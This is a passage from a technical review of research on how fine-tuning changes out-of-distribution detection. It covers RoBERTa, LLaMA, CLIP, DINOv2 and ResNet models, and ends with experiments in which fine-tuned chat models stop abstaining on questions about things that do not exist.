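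- Task-adaptive pre-training first has the model guess hidden words in the new data for three epochs, then switches to cross-entropy.
- Supervised contrastive learning adds a loss that pulls the features of same-class examples together and pushes different classes apart.

With the 20 Newsgroups collection as ID data, they tested seven OOD collections. The base model's FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score was 0% on six of them and 1.2% on the seventh, a set of IMDB film reviews. Every fine-tuned version did worse on all seven. On RTE, a set of logical-inference sentences, FPR95 was 24.8% after fine-tuning with contrastive learning, 28.5% with cross-entropy and 35.2% with task-adaptive pre-training.

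The result reversed on the held-back news categories, which come from the same source (HuffPost) as the known ones. Fine-tuning raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 81.6% to 92.5%, and the Mahalanobis AUROC from 55.0%, barely better than guessing, to 87.7%. The main results list identical figures for cross-entropy and contrastive learning on these categories, which looks like a copying error. The separate epoch-by-epoch results for cross-entropy differ from those figures by less than three points, so the conclusion stands.

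The geometry of the features helps explain the reversal. In the base model, the average features of the 20 newsgroup topics pointed in directions only 1.5 degrees apart. The whole collection formed one tight cluster, with text from other sources outside it. One epoch of fine-tuning spread the topics to about 90 degrees apart. A new class can now fall in the gaps between topics, but text from another source may land among the scattered clusters.

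In fine-tuned models, the nearest-neighbour score worsens once *k* exceeds the number of training examples in a class, because the *k*-th neighbour then belongs to a different cluster. The base model has no class clusters, so it has no such limit. When Uppaal and colleagues took features from one layer closer to the output, the cross-entropy model's FPR95 on RTE rose from 28.5% to 37.3%, while on held-back news it barely changed. One would expect this if the layers nearest the output keep the least information about anything except the classes.

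The table shows when the damage occurs. It gives the Mahalanobis FPR95 by epoch for cross-entropy training, with ID accuracy in brackets. SST-2 is the set of film-review snippets that Hendrycks and colleagues used for training.

| ID data → OOD data | Base model | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 0% (5%) | 22.1% (79.1%) | 24.3% (84.3%) | 28.5% (85.8%) |
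| IMDB → SST-2 | 0.4% (50%) | 25.4% (93.8%) | 47.8% (92.7%) | 61.8% (93.9%) |
| HuffPost, known → held-back categories | 93.9% (5%) | 62.6% (74.5%) | 52.5% (87.2%) | 47.9% (89.0%) |

On RTE, most of the decline in detection came in the first epoch, along with most of the gain in accuracy. On the film reviews, detection kept getting worse after accuracy had stopped improving much. Accuracy levelled off after one epoch, but FPR95 more than doubled over the next nine, which is why Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early.

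The direction of change also depends on the detection score. Between the first and tenth epochs on RTE, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 96.1% to 94.5%, while the softmax confidence AUROC rose from 75.7% to 83.3%. Someone who tracked only softmax confidence would have concluded that fine-tuning was improving detection. The lowest Mahalanobis AUROC was still far above the highest softmax confidence AUROC, so switching to softmax confidence would not have made up for the decline.

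Most of these figures come from single runs. Uppaal and colleagues repeated two of the newsgroup tests three times and found no meaningful difference.

### Separating the two kinds of shift

Only one of those tests, IMDB against SST-2, isolated non-semantic shift. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, built eight benchmarks, four for each kind of shift, and averaged every result over five random seeds. For non-semantic shift, they kept the task and changed the source. A sentiment classifier trained on short film reviews received long ones, and a toxic-language classifier trained on tweets received Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw collection. They also ran both tests in reverse. For semantic shift, they held back categories from two news collections and used requests with unknown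 purposes from two collections of commands to digital assistants.

The table shows the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score on RoBERTa.

| ID data → OOD data | Shift | Base model | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDB | Non-semantic | 0.01% | 91.3% |
| IMDB → SST-2 | Non-semantic | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Tweets → Wikipedia comments | Non-semantic | 44.4% | 88.5% |
| Wikipedia comments → tweets | Non-semantic | 73.7% | 96.3% |
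| HuffPost news, new categories | Semantic | 90.1% | 58.2% |
| AG News, new categories | Semantic | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| ROSTD, unknown requests | Semantic | 31.3% | 1.1% |
| CLINC150, unknown requests | Semantic | 73.3% | 12.3% |

Fine-tuning made detection worse in all four non-semantic tests and better in all four semantic ones. On average, FPR95 under non-semantic shift rose from 29.9% to 81.0% and AUROC fell from 93.3% to 72.3%. Under semantic shift, FPR95 fell from 70.7% to 33.9% and AUROC rose from 74.2% to 88.5%. The nearest-neighbour score gave nearly the same pattern. A prior shift alone cannot explain the changes in AUROC.

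The two research groups' results agree closely where their tests overlap. On IMDB against SST-2, Chen and colleagues trained for at most five epochs and measured an FPR95 of 47.8%, the same figure that Uppaal and colleagues' model had after its fifth epoch. Only the exactness of the match is luck. Chen and colleagues also found the reversal in BERT and in a larger version of RoBERTa. In both, FPR95 under non-semantic shift rose from about 60% to about 84%, so they started with a higher FPR95 than the smaller RoBERTa but ended with a similar one.

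The evidence that fine-tuning helps is weaker than the evidence that it harms. Chen and colleagues had represented each text by the features of a single special token at its start. When they instead averaged the base model's features over all tokens in its first and last layers, its FPR95 under semantic shift dropped from 70.7% to 47.5% without any training, which cut fine-tuning's apparent advantage from 37 points to 14. Under non-semantic shift, the base model's FPR95 rose only from 29.9% to 36.0%, still far below the fine-tuned model's 81.0%. A fully fair comparison would average the fine-tuned model's features too, but much of fine-tuning's apparent benefit in detecting new classes may come from a poor choice of features for the base model.

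Failing to flag long reviews as unfamiliar may be harmless, because a sentiment classifier trained on short reviews can usually handle long ones. The large RoBERTa model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on SST-2 classified 92.8% of IMDB reviews correctly, against 95.6% on SST-2 itself. A fine-tuned classifier that stops treating length as a sign of unfamiliarity has arguably learned something true about its task. Chen and colleagues reply that accuracy often falls on shifted text and that a cautious system should reject such text where errors could do serious harm. That policy is reasonable for some uses, but on IMDB it would discard many correct answers.

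This defence doesn't apply to inputs for which the specialist has no right answer. No newsgroup topic describes an image caption, yet Uppaal and colleagues' cross-entropy model had an FPR95 of 17.5% on captions, against 0% for the base model. Chen and colleagues ran similar tests with text from entirely different tasks, which combines both kinds of shift. Average FPR95 rose from 0.01% to 15.8% for a newsgroup classifier and from 35.8% to 48.8% for a film-review classifier. So the reversal seems to depend on whether the source of the text changes. When it does, fine-tuning makes detection worse even if the topic also changes.

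### Sentence length as a clue to the cause

Chen and colleagues attribute the harm to feature distortion. They argue that pre-training teaches a model to represent general properties of text, and that fine-tuning discards the properties that the fine-tuning labels don't depend on. Length is a likely example. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 snippets 19, so a detector that measured only length could separate them almost perfectly.

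To test this, Chen and colleagues saved copies of RoBERTa at intervals while fine-tuning it on SST-2. They froze each copy and trained small classifiers, called probes, to extract specific information from its features. One probe predicted a sentence's length, and another predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. They trained each probe on 100,000 sentences and tested it on 10,000. As fine-tuning went on, accuracy on SST-2's film reviews tended to rise while both probes became less accurate, and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews also fell. Chen and colleagues saw similar trends on their other non-semantic benchmarks.

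This is suggestive because the length probe measures a cue that would help with the detection task. The toxicity benchmarks are consistent with this. Wikipedia comments are only about four times as long as tweets, while the film reviews differ twelvefold in length, and the base model was much worse at telling the comments from the tweets.

But many things change steadily during training, and any two of them will be correlated. The ability to notice swapped words, which the word-order probe measures, declined alongside detection, though it shouldn't help much in telling the two review collections apart because both are ordinary English. A probe can therefore follow the trend without measuring the cue that matters for detection.

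The simplest causal test would be to cut IMDB reviews to about 19 tokens. If the base model could no longer reject them, length was the cue. A more precise test would remove the directions that encode length from the base model's features and check whether its FPR95 rose towards 91%. If detection hardly changed, fine-tuning must impair it in some other way.

Chen and colleagues came closest with three training methods designed to preserve pre-trained features. These methods lowered average FPR95 under non-semantic shift from 81.0% to between 60.3% and 78.4%. The reduction supports feature distortion in general as an explanation, but it doesn't isolate the role of length, because the methods protect many features at once. Even the best method left FPR95 at about twice the base model's 29.9%.

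### Larger models that generate text

So far, only half of the reversal has carried over to larger models. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA, a family of generative models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the smallest with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They trained the model to write the name of the class instead of attaching a classifier's output layer. Earlier, in *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, Cho, Park and colleagues (2023) had compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and other methods on three sets of user requests, but they trained even generative models as classifiers.

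The table gives the FPR95 that Liu, Zhan and colleagues reported for the 7-billion-parameter model using Mahalanobis distance. In the last two rows, the ID data come from half of CLINC150's categories of banking or travel requests, and the OOD data come from the other half.

| ID data → OOD data | Base model | Fine-tuned with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → other collections | 0% | 0.3% |
| SST-2 → other collections | 0% | 0.4% |
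| CLINC150 banking, new categories | 56.8% | 23.1% |
| CLINC150 travel, new categories | 68.0% | 4.5% |

Fine-tuning still greatly improved the detection of new classes, but it did almost no harm to the detection of text from other sources. This is evidence against a general rule that fine-tuning erodes detection, though it has a large gap. Liu, Zhan and colleagues left IMDB out of the OOD data for SST-2 because both collections concern sentiment. RoBERTa's FPR95 had risen from 0.01% to 91.3% on that pair, and without it their study has no test of purely non-semantic shift. The OOD collections they did use may also have been too easy to reveal moderate damage.

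It's not obvious what protected LLaMA, because its size, the use of LoRA and the way it gave its answers all differed from the earlier experiments. One comparison suggests it was the way it answered. When Liu, Zhan and colleagues replaced LLaMA's word-predicting output with a classifier's output layer and trained it on SST-2, the distance-based scores did worse than under generative fine-tuning, so size alone evidently doesn't prevent the problem. The researchers suggest that writing class names stays closer to the model's pre-training task, which is plausible, but they didn't test this separately.

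LLaMA's features were also better for measuring distance. In the large RoBERTa model, the features of any two CLINC150 requests pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.999 (identical directions give 1). In LLaMA the average was 0.47. After both models were fine-tuned on banking requests, the AUROC for detecting new categories was 95.8% for LLaMA and 82.1% for RoBERTa. When RoBERTa's training data included questions about a bank balance but not questions about bills, it often mistook questions such as "what are my bills this month" for balance questions. Theory predicted this exception, in which the features of a new class fall within the cluster of a known one.

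Fine-tuning may also help less as base models improve. With a score based on cosine distance, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA had an FPR95 of 20.0% on new banking categories and 7.6% on new travel categories without any fine-tuning. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model did only slightly better, at 14.7% and 4.9%.

In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) divided the probability that the base model gives a text by the probability that the fine-tuned model gives it. A high ratio marks the text as unfamiliar. With Llama 2 and Mistral models fine-tuned on 20 Newsgroups, this ratio separated the posts from SST-2, RTE and IMDB with an AUROC of at least 99.5%. The probability from one model alone gave an AUROC of about 1% on SST-2, because SST-2 texts almost always got higher probabilities than the posts. Length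 is probably the reason again, since a text's probability is a product over its tokens, so short snippets score higher than long posts. The two models together clearly contain enough information to recognize unfamiliar text, but this result doesn't show how much of it the fine-tuned model retains on its own.

More recent work has added little to the before-and-after evidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, still presents the LLaMA findings as what is known about fine-tuning and detection. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compares a fine-tuned RoBERTa with Claude, a general-purpose model given only instructions, on requests from CLINC150. Claude caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests and RoBERTa caught 58.1%, while the two had similar accuracy on the rest.

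These are different models, so the gap can't be attributed to fine-tuning. It also may not be entirely a gap in ability. The study reports F1 scores, which combine the share of out-of-scope requests caught with the share of rejections that were correct. These scores imply that about 98% of RoBERTa's rejections were correct, against 84% of Claude's. RoBERTa rejected requests much less readily, and a stricter threshold for accepting them would have caught more out-of-scope requests but also wrongly rejected more in-scope ones.

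## Experiments on image and image-text models

The text experiments measured how much fine-tuning changes rejection, and some image experiments also show where in the network the damage occurs. The image results disagree more than the text results, partly because researchers have trained anything from whole networks to a few vectors that stand in for words.

### Better features, worse answers

Mai and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on photographs of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and fine-tuned it on sketches, paintings and cartoons from half of the classes. They then tested it on artwork from all of them. Averaged over two collections, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 81.3% on the classes used in fine-tuning and fell from 23.8% to 3.5% on the others.

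Mai and colleagues tested whether the network had really forgotten the classes absent from the fine-tuning data, as it appeared to have. They bypassed the output layer and used a nearest-class-mean test, which averages the features of some labelled images from each class and assigns each new image to the class with the closest average. On this test, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5% after fine-tuning, so the features had become better at identifying those classes.

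The damage therefore had to lie in how the output layer used the features. Let *S* be the set of fine-tuning classes, *U* the set of absent classes, and $z_c$ the number *e* raised to the logit of class *c*. The softmax probability of an absent class is then a product of two fractions:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{j\in U}z_j}{\sum_{j\in S}z_j+\sum_{j\in U}z_j}\times\frac{z_c}{\sum_{j\in U}z_j}$$

The first fraction is the probability that the image belongs to an absent class. The second is the probability that it belongs to class *c*, given that it belongs to an absent class.

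Suppose a network is given a sketch of a violin and assigns logits of 8 to "violin", 6 to "cello" and 7 to "hammer", and that only "hammer" is a fine-tuning class. The first fraction is 0.76 and the second is 0.88, so the probability of "violin" is their product, 0.67. If fine-tuning lowers the violin and cello logits by 3 each, the second fraction is still 0.88, but the first drops to 0.13. The network now classifies the sketch as "hammer", although it distinguishes violins from cellos as well as before.

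Mai and colleagues found this pattern in their trained networks. When they let a network choose only among absent classes, its accuracy rose in the first few epochs and then held steady. Meanwhile, a growing share of images from absent classes had their highest logit on a fine-tuning class, until most did. Adding one well-chosen constant to every absent-class logit raised accuracy on those classes to 47.6%, which confirms that most of the loss was a bias toward the fine-tuning classes.

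The bias is nearly uniform because no training image ever rewards an absent class. Each update pushes all the absent logits down in much the same way, so their order survives. The improvement in the features is more surprising. Mai and colleagues offer a preliminary explanation using a two-layer linear network, in which one training step with learning rate η on *N* images changes the features *z* of any image *x* by

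$$\Delta z=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (x_i^\top x)\,\nabla_{z_i}L$$

The features of *x* move most in the directions that help the training images $x_i$ most similar to it. A sketched violin has a lot in common with a sketched hammer, so a network that adapts to sketches of hammers may also get better at sketches of violins.

That explanation predicts smaller gains when the fine-tuning classes are unlike the absent ones, which is what Mai and colleagues found. Fine-tuning on 118 dog breeds improved recognition of the absent classes by about 5 points, compared with 16 points for 118 randomly chosen classes. In a collection of household and office objects, fine-tuning on only five classes worsened recognition of the rest by 3 to 7 points.

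The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, mattered even more. The good results came from stochastic gradient descent. To compare it with Adam, Mai and colleagues plotted accuracy on the two groups of classes for every constant correction and measured the area under the curve. On the household objects, the area was about 0.50 for the base model and 0.63 after stochastic gradient descent. With Adam at its default learning rate, it was between 0.04 and 0.24, and no constant correction could make up for the drop. Cutting Adam's learning rate a hundredfold raised the area to about 0.63.

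These experiments are analogous to OOD detection, but the network had learned the absent classes in pre-training and had an output for each, so its logits for them could be corrected. The nearest-class-mean test also used labelled images of the absent classes. A skin classifier given an image of an unlisted disease has no output for that disease and no labelled examples of it. Features that could separate eczema from psoriasis, given examples of both, may still place both among the known tumours.

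### Learning a prompt for a frozen model

The strongest evidence that fine-tuning can help comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which produces a feature vector. The encoders were trained to produce vectors that point in similar directions for an image and its caption. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the image's. This works without fine-tuning, so fine-tuned versions of CLIP can be compared with the original model.

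Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, adapted CLIP using 16 images per class and kept both encoders frozen. One method, CoOp, replaces the words "a photo of a" with four learned vectors. CoCoOp adds a small network that adjusts those vectors for each image. TipAdaptor needs no training. It stores the features of the example images and compares new images with both those features and the captions. A variant, TipAdaptorF, trains the stored features.

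If $s_k(x)$ is the cosine similarity between an image and the caption for class *k*, the simplest OOD score is the maximum similarity, $\max_k s_k(x)$. Maximum concept matching, or MCM, instead applies a softmax to the similarities:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_k\frac{e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how sharply the score favours the best match. The table gives the FPR95 for Caltech-101, a varied collection of objects, averaged over four OOD collections of nature photographs, scenes and textures.

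| Method | Training | Maximum similarity | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, class names only | None | 37.96% | 15.28% |
| TipAdaptor | None | 13.86% | 6.19% |
| TipAdaptorF | Stored features | 14.78% | 6.07% |
| CoOp | Prompt | 8.35% | 6.41% |
| CoCoOp | Prompt and small network | 5.94% | 5.02% |

With the maximum-similarity score, CoCoOp cut the error from 37.96% to 5.94%. But most of that improvement is possible without fine-tuning. Switching plain CLIP to the MCM score lowers its error to 15.28%, and TipAdaptor, which uses example images but no training, reaches 6.19%. With MCM, CoCoOp's error is about one percentage point lower than TipAdaptor's. CoCoOp differs from plain CLIP in both training and access to example images, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

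On Ming and Li's more specialized datasets, the maximum-similarity FPR95 was near zero both before and after fine-tuning. With CoCoOp, it went from 0.07% to 0.02% on a dataset of car models and from 0.07% to 0.08% on one of cat and dog breeds. Telling a car from a texture or a landscape is easy, so these results don't show whether the tuned model could reject a car model missing from its list.

Because the encoders are frozen, CoOp and CoCoOp also can't remove information from the image features, which are the same before and after training. They change only the caption vectors with which CLIP compares each image, and Ming and Li measured changes of just a few degrees. On Caltech-101, these small changes put familiar images closer to their nearest caption and OOD images farther from theirs.

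### Tuned captions on a new task

In *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a tuned model a second task and found that moving the caption vectors can also do harm. They started from NegLabel, which adds 10,000 words unrelated to the known classes to CLIP's list of captions. An image counts as familiar if its similarity is concentrated on the known classes and as unfamiliar if much of it is to the extra words. They then rescaled and shifted CLIP's caption vectors using four images from each ImageNet class.

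On ImageNet this barely changed the FPR95, which went from 25.40% to 25.02%. They next replaced the ImageNet class names with the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested whether the tuned model could accept CIFAR-10 photographs while rejecting digits, house numbers, places and textures. Its FPR95 was 26.08%, compared with 12.15% for untuned CLIP.

The test measures how well a tuned model can serve as a detector for a different task. Zhu and colleagues describe the result as poor generalization to "unseen classes", although the CIFAR-10 classes are the ones the detector is supposed to accept. This failure is less serious than accepting an unlisted disease as a known one, but it matters to a developer who wants to reuse a specialized model. The result also shows that changing very few parameters, with both encoders frozen, can damage an ability that CLIP had before tuning.

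LAPT, a prompt-tuning method that Zhu and colleagues used as a comparison, had a similar drawback. It improved the FPR95 on ImageNet to 23.40%, but its average on three sets of new classes was 40.43%, worse than the 35.82% for untuned CLIP with NegLabel. When the familiar images were sketches, artworks and other unusual versions of the ImageNet classes, LAPT's FPR95 was 44.90% and untuned CLIP's was 30.26%. Tuning on ordinary photographs apparently made sketches of known objects harder to distinguish from unknown objects.

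When Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for moving the captions far from their original positions, most of the harm on CIFAR-10 disappeared. This supports their view that the tuned captions had lost general knowledge from pre-training.

Geng and Chen (2024), in *Model Reprogramming Outperforms Fine-tuning on Out-of-distribution Data in Text-Image Encoders*, tested full fine-tuning of CLIP, training only an output layer, learned prompts and several mixed methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They concluded that all of these methods, which they call "intrusive", can impair both the detection of new classes and accuracy on known classes in an unfamiliar style.

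Their alternative, model reprogramming, leaves CLIP's parameters alone and learns a change to its inputs. It resizes each photograph, surrounds it with a border of learned pixels and alters the caption's word vectors in a similar way. A second version mixes the resulting features with the original ones:

$$F(x)=(1-\alpha)\,f(\psi(x))+\alpha\,f(x)$$

Here *f* is the image encoder, ψ adds the border and α sets the share of the original features. Geng and Chen combined accuracy, generalization and OOD detection into one average. This version beat the next best method on that average by 2.78% in the CIFAR tests and 0.69% in the ImageNet tests. The ImageNet gain is small, and we can't tell from a combined average how much of the gain was in detection.

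The intrusiveness of the other methods doesn't fully explain the difference either, because Geng and Chen also count learned prompts and a trained output layer as harmful, and both leave the encoders untouched. The conflict with Ming and Li more likely comes from the OOD score. Geng and Chen used the maximum softmax probability. Ming and Li tuned a smaller version of CLIP with CoOp on Caltech-101 and measured an FPR95 of 26.40% for that score at CLIP's default temperature, compared with 6.17% for MCM. A researcher using the first score could mistake the effect of a badly chosen temperature for damage to the model.

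### Does near-OOD detection need fine-tuning?

Researchers call an input near-OOD if it closely resembles the known classes, as a truck resembles a car, and far-OOD if it is quite different, as a texture is. In 2021, Stanislav Fort, Jie Ren and Balaji Lakshminarayanan argued in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that good near-OOD detection depends on fine-tuning all the parameters of a large Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Their detector used the Mahalanobis distance to each class mean, so it also needed class labels.

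*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi, 2024) introduces a benchmark whose results support this view for one kind of shift. The benchmark uses five datasets, ranging from aerial photographs to car models, and splits the classes of each at random into known and unknown halves. Both halves come from the same source, so a detector can't succeed by noticing a different style of image. With a nearest-neighbour score, full fine-tuning raised DINOv2's average AUROC from 79.8% when frozen to 88.6%.

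The benefit was less clear when the style changed as well. In one test, Cappio Borlino and colleagues fine-tuned the model on known classes in five visual styles and tested it on known and unknown classes in a sixth, such as clip art. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 71.3% to 74.8%, so known and unknown images were better separated overall. But it also raised the FPR95 from 80.8% to 83.2%, because the lowest-scoring known images had moved down among the unknown ones, and a threshold low enough to accept 95% of known images also accepted more unknown ones.

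CLIP without fine-tuning had an AUROC of 81.7% on this test, higher than either version of DINOv2. CLIP used only the names of the known classes, and a name such as "violin" is the same whether the image is a photograph or clip art.

Full fine-tuning did worst on far-OOD images. When the known data was ImageNet and the OOD data was nature photographs, scenes and textures, the frozen DINOv2 had an AUROC of 92.5% and an FPR95 of 31.6%. Cappio Borlino and colleagues tried several scoring methods on the fine-tuned version, and its best AUROC was 90.4% and its best FPR95 was 41.6%.

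In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (May 2026), Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil challenged the case for fine-tuning for near-OOD detection as well. They used a frozen DINOv3-L, the largest model they tested from the successor to DINOv2. The known images came from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the OOD images came from CIFAR-10. The detector used no class labels and reached an AUROC of 94.3%, close to that of the fine-tuned models in the 2021 study.

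Their detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the frozen features of familiar images. At any point *z* in feature space, this model estimates *s(z)*, the direction and rate at which familiar features become more common. The detector then computes

$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{\kappa(z)}$$

where κ measures how sharply the distribution curves at that point. For a standard bell-shaped cloud in many dimensions, *T* is close to 1 for typical points. Real features may have a different typical value, so the detector learns the usual range from familiar images and flags anything that falls outside it.

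The elaborate method was unnecessary with a good enough encoder. The table gives AUROCs for a much simpler detector, which uses the Mahalanobis distance to a single average of all the familiar features. The harder test uses 200 ImageNet classes and averages the results for two sets of OOD images similar to those classes.

| Frozen encoder | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 200 ImageNet classes against similar images |
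|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 86.4% | 70.7% |
| DINOv3, base | 92.3% | 79.7% |
| DINOv3, large | 97.0% | 88.7% |

On the harder test, ReSCOPED was 9 points worse than this simple detector with the small encoder but only half a point worse with the large one. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the quality of the frozen features now matters more than the choice of detector.

Their result shows that fine-tuning is no longer needed for a high AUROC on this benchmark. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning would help or harm DINOv3, because they didn't fine-tune it. They compared a recent frozen encoder with older fine-tuned ones, so part of the difference comes from five years of progress in pre-training. The 2021 claim may well have been right about the encoders of its time. Performance on the harder ImageNet test could still improve considerably, and the same-source results for DINOv2 suggest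 that fine-tuning could provide some of that improvement.

### More accurate classifiers that reject less well

Sagar Vaze and colleagues found in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need* (2022) that classifiers with higher accuracy on their known classes were also better at identifying images from new ones. Intuitively, a network that identifies sparrows more accurately should also be better at detecting that a finch isn't one. This suggests that fine-tuning might improve rejection if it makes a classifier more accurate.

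The relationship between accuracy and OOD detection depends on the data and on how the classifier reached its accuracy. Wang, Vaze and colleagues later found that OOD detection improved with accuracy on small datasets but worsened with it on large ones. They also found that unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter feature vectors than familiar ones. Scores that retain this difference in length, such as the energy score and the maximum logit, were among the most reliable in their tests.

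In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) identified a case in which that signal weakened as accuracy rose. The software library Torchvision offers two versions of many pre-trained image networks, which share an architecture, but the second version uses a newer training recipe. For ResNet-50, the new recipe raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9%. With the maximum logit as the score, the AUROC fell from 83.0% to 72.8% and the FPR95 rose from 53.0% to 84.8%.

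Xiong and colleagues trained smaller networks with one change to the recipe at a time and traced most of the loss to two techniques:

- Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class, typically by about a tenth, and spreads the difference over all the classes.
- Mixup blends two training images and gives the network a blend of their labels as the target.

Both techniques discourage extreme confidence. Longer training and methods that altered only the images, such as by erasing part of them, had little effect on detection.

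Lowering logits doesn't necessarily make unfamiliar images harder to detect. Suppose a familiar image has a maximum logit of 20 and an unfamiliar one has 14. Subtracting 5 from each leaves the gap at 6. But if training lowers the first by 40% and the second by 15%, they fall to 12 and 11.9, and the gap shrinks to 0.1. Xiong and colleagues proved that a larger percentage drop for familiar images lowers the AUROC, provided that their logits were positive to begin with. They then measured the drops and found that label smoothing and mixup lowered familiar images' logits by a larger percentage than unfamiliar images' logits.

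The features were damaged much less. With a nearest-neighbour score, ResNet-50's AUROC fell only from 80.6% to 79.9%. When Xiong and colleagues retrained just the output layer without the two techniques, the maximum-logit AUROC recovered to 83.1% and accuracy stayed at 80.3%. The FPR95 recovered only to 63.1%, so some damage remained. As in Mai and colleagues' experiments, most of the loss was in the output layer, although the cause was different.

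These networks were trained on the full set of ImageNet classes, so narrow data did not cause their poor rejection of unfamiliar images. If a developer trains a specialist with label smoothing and its maximum logit no longer flags unfamiliar images, the label smoothing could be the cause, rather than the narrow data. A nearest-neighbour score would be a quick way to check.

### Why the studies disagree

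The clearest contrast is between frozen and fully trained image encoders when the OOD images come from another source. Ming and Li and Cappio Borlino and colleagues both used ImageNet as the known data and the same four OOD collections. Using the MCM score, CLIP had an FPR95 of 37.7% with CoOp, compared with the 43.9% that Zhu and colleagues list for untuned CLIP. Full fine-tuning raised DINOv2's FPR95 from 31.6% to 41.6%. The comparison isn't controlled, because the base models and the amounts of training data differ, but the results are what one would expect if a frozen encoder keeps cues about an image's source and full fine-tuning discards some of them.

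Full fine-tuning looks much better when the shift is purely semantic. DINOv2 gained almost nine points of AUROC on new classes from the same source, and RoBERTa similarly improved on held-back news categories. Mai and colleagues' features also improved for classes absent from fine-tuning in the same artistic styles. Freezing the encoders isn't a complete safeguard, as the move from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 showed.

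The choice of score can exaggerate both harm and benefit. Maximum similarity made untuned CLIP look worse than it was, which inflated the gain from prompts. The maximum logit exaggerated how much information the newer ResNet-50's features had lost. A before-and-after test that uses only one of these scores may measure how well the score suits each model rather than a change in ability.

Fine-tuning has less room to help a model that already recognizes unfamiliar inputs well. It couldn't noticeably improve a car classifier that already rejected 99.9% of landscapes and textures, but CLIP on Caltech-101 and DINOv2 on new classes both had plenty of room for improvement. Frozen encoders have since improved most on the near-OOD tests where fine-tuning used to help most, so fine-tuning may help a 2026 encoder much less than it helped a 2021 one.

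## Experiments on language models that generate answers

After pre-training, developers train chat models on examples of good replies, which teaches them to say when they don't know something. Further fine-tuning could plausibly undo this habit. Most of the controlled experiments on this use open models from 2024 with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

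### Abstention after learning new facts

Shen and colleagues ran the most direct test. They fine-tuned separate copies of two chat models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on three sets of questions and answers. The first set covered 20 fictional contracts between companies with random names such as Wnzatj SAS, the second 200 fictional authors, and the third real news from the first half of 2025, after the models' training data ends.

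They then asked each copy 187 questions about things that don't exist, such as the lifespan of a mythical creature from "RYFUNOP". Human judges counted a reply as abstention only if it clearly admitted to not knowing and referred to the content of the question. The table gives the share of questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Contracts | Authors | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
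| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Full | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | LoRA | 0% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Full | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LoRA | 4.7% | 15.2% | 5.8% |

Shen and colleagues first checked that both base models could abstain on unfamiliar material, but they do not report the base models' scores. Those scores were probably high, because the two models abstained on 95% to 100% of the questions after training with the researchers' own method, which is designed to keep a model close to its original behaviour.

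The judges' standard was strict enough that a bare "I don't know" would fail it. This may explain part of the LoRA results. After training on the fictional authors, a search for stock phrases of ignorance found them in 21.5% of Llama's replies and 23.6% of Qwen's, more than the judges accepted. The strict standard doesn't explain the zeros for full fine-tuning, because the same search found no stock phrases in those models' replies.

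Shen and colleagues asked Llama whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025 (the answer is Pope Francis). The base model replied that it wasn't aware of any such announcement and asked for more context. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, the model answered, "The death of a 14-year-old boy." When they asked the fine-tuned model for the delivery address in a contract absent from its training data, it made one up, 953 Aupudl Street, in the style of the addresses it had memorized.

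LoRA offered little protection, although it changes far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. In the earlier classification experiments, distances between LLaMA's features could be used to detect text from other sources almost as well after LoRA fine-tuning as before. The models and tests differ, but together the results suggest that fine-tuning erodes verbal abstention more easily than the internal differences between familiar and unfamiliar text.

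The experiment probably made the loss more severe than it would be in ordinary use, because the models memorized their training answers almost perfectly, many of those answers were only a few words long, and none were abstentions. When Shen and colleagues added examples of abstaining on questions the base models couldn't answer, the fine-tuned models abstained on 49% to 81% of the test questions. Training briefly on long, varied replies, some of which express doubt, might do much less damage.

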